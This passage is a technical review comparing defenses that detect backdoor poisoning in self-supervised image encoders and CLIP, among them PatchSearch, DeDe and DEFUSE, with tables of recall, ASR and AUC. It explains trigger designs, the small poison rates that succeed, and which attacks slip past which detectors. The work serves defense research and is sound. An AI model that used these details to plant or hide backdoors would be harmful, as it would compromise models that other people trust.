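| 1 | 100 | 80.1 | 0.4 | 43.8 | 81.8 |
| 5 | 30 | 98.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 77.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 97.8 | 0.4 | 59.8 | 78.1 |

At the 1% rate, the looser setting left about 17 of the 500 poisoned images and removed about 5,000 clean ones. The resulting ASR of 13.3% is close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. The stricter setting kept almost all the clean images but left about 100 poisoned ones, enough for a working backdoor. At the 5% rate, it left only about 55 poisoned images, yet the attack still succeeded 59.8% of the time. Either this trigger needs very few images or the results vary a lot between training runs. A defender who can't measure ASR has no obvious way to tell which setting is better.

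OPTICS, a related algorithm that is less sensitive to its settings, found 99.6% of the poisoned images at the 1% rate without removing any clean ones. It took 1.5 hours even on CIFAR-10, a small dataset, while DBSCAN took about 10 seconds.

The researchers also tried to repair a model trained after poor filtering. They removed network channels that looked unusually sensitive, judging by the weights alone. This cut the ASR from 43.8% to 12.6% and lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

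### Isolated embeddings in image-text training

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, look for nearly the opposite sign. They study CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The basic attack adds a 16×16 patch to unrelated pictures and gives them captions about bananas. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, or about 230 out of 2.3 million, gave an ASR of 100%.

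The defender trains CLIP on the suspect set and compares image embeddings within random batches. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor in the batch, and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbors. One of the scores they test is

$$\text{SLOF}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

If an image is 0.9 away from its 16th-nearest neighbor, and each of its neighbors is 0.3 away from its own 16th-nearest neighbor, the image's score is 3. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. A variant called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the embeddings fill near that neighbor.

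The two papers can both be right, because they compare different numbers of images. A tight group of poisoned images looks dense when all of them are present. But in a batch of 1,024 at a 0.01% poison rate, a poisoned image has a 90% chance of being the only poisoned image in the batch. Its nearest neighbors are then clean images some distance away, so it looks isolated.

Huang and colleagues report results as AUC, the chance that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With a ResNet-50, DAO reached at least 0.97 on all ten attacks, which included patches, color filters, warped images, blended pictures and Sun and colleagues' image-specific trigger. With a ViT-B, its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.98. The lowest AUC was for a patch placed only on pictures whose captions already mentioned the target, which was the closest of the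 ten attacks to Saha and colleagues' method.

Removing the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and retraining a ResNet-50 gave an ASR below 1% for most attacks. Accuracy dropped little because the set contained so many worthless images, such as "no longer available" placeholders. For the patch attack, removing 1% was enough, though that still means discarding about 23,000 pairs to get rid of 230 poisoned ones.

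Once CLIP had been trained, scoring the whole set took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. The method needs no trusted data or outside model. Huang and colleagues also ran it on a larger set, CC12M, and no published test of PatchSearch has used a set close to that size.

Using the scores, the researchers also found a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. The top-ranked images included near-identical birthday cakes with the same caption, which appeared 798 times. The researchers reconstructed a trigger pattern from their model and pasted it onto ImageNet pictures, where it worked 92.4% of the time. A pattern reconstructed from a public model trained on CC12M worked 98.9% of the time.

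### Trusted images and trusted encoders

*ASSET* (2023) presents a training-set filter that uses a small set of images known to be clean. It trains a detector to lower a loss on these trusted images and raise it on the suspect ones. For clean images in the suspect set, the two effects roughly cancel. Poisoned images have no counterpart in the trusted set, so their loss stays high and the filter can detect them. The paper's tests on labeled data cover seven attacks, including patches, blended pictures, warping and image-specific triggers.

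Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, reran ASSET on encoders trained without labels. They gave it 5,000 clean images for contrastive encoders and 500 for CLIP. ASSET's AUC was 0.98 against BadEncoder but 0.80 against CTRL, where it caught 89.6% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 30.2% of the clean ones. These figures may overstate ASSET's performance, because its results were unstable and the researchers reported the best epoch. They were also testing a competitor to their own method.

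A trusted encoder can replace the trusted training images. *The Platonic Defense* builds on evidence that large encoders trained separately converge on which images they represent as similar. If a suspect encoder groups a picture with Rottweilers while two trusted ones group it with teapots, someone may have tampered with the suspect encoder.

The embeddings of different encoders can't be compared directly, so the defender trains a network to translate them into a common form. The network sees embeddings that came from the same image and embeddings that came from different images, and learns to tell them apart. Its agreement score is

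$$\text{agreement} = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(h_s, h_k) + \beta$$

where $h_s$ is the translated embedding from the suspect encoder, $h_k$ is the one from trusted encoder $k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. Low agreement marks an input as suspicious. A second version of the network replaces the suspect embedding with one that fits the trusted encoders.

This defense screens inputs to a trained encoder. In the main tests, two public encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, serve as references, and the comparison network is trained on clean ImageNet images. The average AUC was 0.94 across seven attacks on image encoders, including patches, CTRL and image-specific triggers. Replacing the embeddings cut the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4%.

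The reference models have to be trustworthy. In a test with four of them, compromising SigLIP2 alone raised the attack success rate to 25.7%, and compromising both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 raised it to 70.3%.

A defender who trusts DINOv2 could use it instead of the suspect encoder. Screening makes more sense when the suspect encoder does something the trusted ones do poorly, such as processing a specialized kind of image. But the trusted encoders are also least reliable for screening those images.

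Disagreement may not work as a filter on PatchSearch's training sets for a more basic reason. The poisoned images in Saha and colleagues' attack show real Rottweilers, so a Rottweiler's embedding is correct for them and there may be little disagreement.

### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

DeDe checks an embedding by trying to turn it back into a picture. The defender trains a decoder that receives the embedding and a few visible pieces of the image, and has to reproduce the whole. With $f(x)$ as the embedding, $m(x)$ as the visible pieces and $h$ as the decoder, the error is

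$$\ell(x) = \lVert x - h(f(x), m(x)) \rVert^2$$

DeDe's decoder normally sees 10% of the image during training but only 1% during testing, when it must rely mainly on the embedding. If a cat image containing the trigger has the embedding of an airplane, the decoder may draw something like a cat-colored airplane, which differs from the input. DeDe flags the image when the reconstruction error exceeds 1.5 times the average training error.

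The decoder can learn from part of the encoder's own training set, even if slightly under 1% of it is poisoned, or from an unrelated public set. The table gives the AUC Hou and colleagues measured. BadEncoder and DRUPE tamper with the encoder directly, and DRUPE also hides triggered embeddings among those of the target category. BadCLIP optimizes its trigger to evade defenses.

| Attack | Trigger | ASSET | DeDe | DeDe, unrelated dataset |
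|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Patch | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| DRUPE | Patch | 0.858 | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| CTRL | Frequency | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| CLIP backdoor | Patch | 0.555 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BadCLIP | Optimized | 0.773 | 0.925 | 0.798 |

To get the CTRL result, the researchers adjusted the decoder's training for that attack. They showed it more of each image and added random-noise embeddings because they knew CTRL's embeddings fall in unusual places. A real defender would not know which attack to prepare for.

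Half the images in these tests carried a trigger, so false alarms made up a smaller share of the flagged images than they would in a training set with few poisoned images. Against CTRL, DeDe caught 87.2% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 12.8% of the clean ones. At those rates, filtering ImageNet-100 would remove about 570 of 650 poisoned images and about 16,000 clean ones, for a precision of about 3%.

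Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, replace the small decoder with SDXL, a public image generator. They fine-tune it to draw a picture from the suspect encoder's embedding. The new picture $\hat{x}$ need not match the original pixel by pixel, because a third network, DINOv2, judges whether the two show the same kind of thing. With $\phi$ as DINOv2, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(\hat{x})}{\lVert \phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert \phi(\hat{x})\rVert}$$

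and a low score marks the image as suspicious. Two photographs of a Rottweiler in different poses can score high even though their pixels have little in common.

Chen and colleagues tested DEFUSE and DeDe on seven attacks that used patches, frequency changes, image-specific triggers and optimized noise. They report AUPRC, which summarizes precision at every level of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.5 in their balanced tests. DEFUSE scored between 0.81 and 0.96, and DeDe scored between 0.46 and 0.73. DeDe scored 0.59 on the CLIP backdoor, where Hou and colleagues had reported perfect separation.

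They say this is because DeDe was designed for 64×64 images and does worse at 224×224. Image size can't fully explain the result, since Hou and colleagues give 224×224 as the image size in their CLIP experiments. Trigger size also seems to matter. In a separate test with a trigger only 4 pixels wide on 32×32 road signs, DeDe's AUC fell to 0.82 while the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. The visible pieces gave the decoder enough information to draw the sign correctly despite the corrupted embedding.

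DEFUSE needs a lot of computation, as well as a generator and training images from outside the dataset it checks. In the main tests, the generator was SDXL, fine-tuned on clean images from the 900 ImageNet categories outside ImageNet-100, although adding 30,000 poisoned images made little difference. With the standard 30 denoising steps per image, checking all of ImageNet-100 would take about 3.8 million passes through a generator far larger than the encoders that PatchSearch runs. The generator also worked on unfamiliar subjects, with an AUC of 0.90 on chest X-rays and 0.98 on skin lesions.

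### PatchSearch against the alternatives

Chen and colleagues also compared PatchSearch with several of these methods at a 1% poison rate. Each method could remove at most 10% of the data, so random removal would catch about 10% of the poisoned images. Each cell gives recall, then ASR after filtering, both in percent.

| Defense | Saha and colleagues' patch | BadEncoder | CLIP backdoor | BadCLIP |
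|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 51.2 | – / 84.1 | – / 95.2 | – / 88.9 |
| PatchSearch, scores only | 23.1 / 58.1 | 27.9 / 91.0 | 11.5 / 87.0 | 8.7 / 85.2 |
| PatchSearch with classifier | 98.3 / 0.9 | 99.9 / 1.2 | 26.9 / 93.0 | 17.8 / 76.2 |
| Huang and colleagues' detector | 8.5 / 70.9 | 13.6 / 93.4 | 93.8 / 2.1 | 19.5 / 84.4 |
| DeDe | 12.2 / 68.7 | 15.9 / 93.7 | 16.0 / 88.3 | 9.3 / 87.3 |
| DEFUSE, scores only | 43.8 / 49.1 | 39.4 / 87.9 | 92.6 / 0.0 | 73.4 / 73.1 |
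| DEFUSE with classifier | 99.8 / 0.1 | 99.9 / 0.1 | 100.0 / 0.1 | 99.9 / 0.0 |

The full PatchSearch did almost as well as DEFUSE on the attack PatchSearch was built for. This independent success is useful because Qian and colleagues got poor results when they reran PatchSearch. However, this test used a ResNet-18 instead of a ViT-B and only one target category.

Most of the difference for both methods came from the classifier. Chen and colleagues describe it as using 10,000 clean images, whereas Tejankar and colleagues train theirs on the suspect set. If the comparison used trusted images, PatchSearch had access to data that its designers assume a defender lacks.

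PatchSearch failed on the CLIP backdoor even though the trigger was an ordinary 50-pixel patch. The paper does not say which step went wrong. Grad-CAM may have worked badly on CLIP's ViT-B, as it seems to have done in Qian and colleagues' rerun.

Huang and colleagues' detector showed the reverse pattern, catching most of the poisoned images in the CLIP backdoor but doing no better than chance on Saha and colleagues' patch. Isolation is a poor clue when poisoned images sit among clean ones of the same category. DEFUSE's scores alone also missed more than half of the poisoned images in Saha and colleagues' attack, as expected when images don't disagree with their embeddings. But that can't be the only reason, because the scores did just as badly on BadEncoder, where triggered images of other categories should disagree with their embeddings.

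### What each method needs

| Method | Main use | Trusted images | Outside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | Filters a training set | None | None |
| Density filter | Filters a training set | None | None |
| Huang and colleagues' detector | Filters a training set | None | None |
| ASSET | Filters a training set | A small clean set | None |
| Platonic Defense | Screens inputs | Images to train the comparison network | DINOv2, SigLIP2 |
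| DeDe | Screens inputs | None, if few images are poisoned | None |
| DEFUSE | Screens inputs or filters a set | Clean images in the main tests | SDXL, DINOv2 |

PatchSearch's main practical advantage is that it works without trusted data, as do the two density methods and, to some extent, DeDe. This can determine the choice of method for someone pretraining on a new kind of image, because there may be no clean dataset to start from and no public encoder that represents such images well.

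Patch search also has the advantage of producing a picture of the suspected trigger. Most alternatives give each image a score, and a person looking at a flagged image may not see why it scored badly. Huang and colleagues could spot the birthday cakes by eye because hundreds of them looked alike, but they would have learned nothing from looking at a faint ripple in the colors.

A defender who has found the trigger with patch search can also trace which websites the poisoned images came from, look for the same pattern in other datasets, and paste it onto test images to check whether the final model still responds to it.
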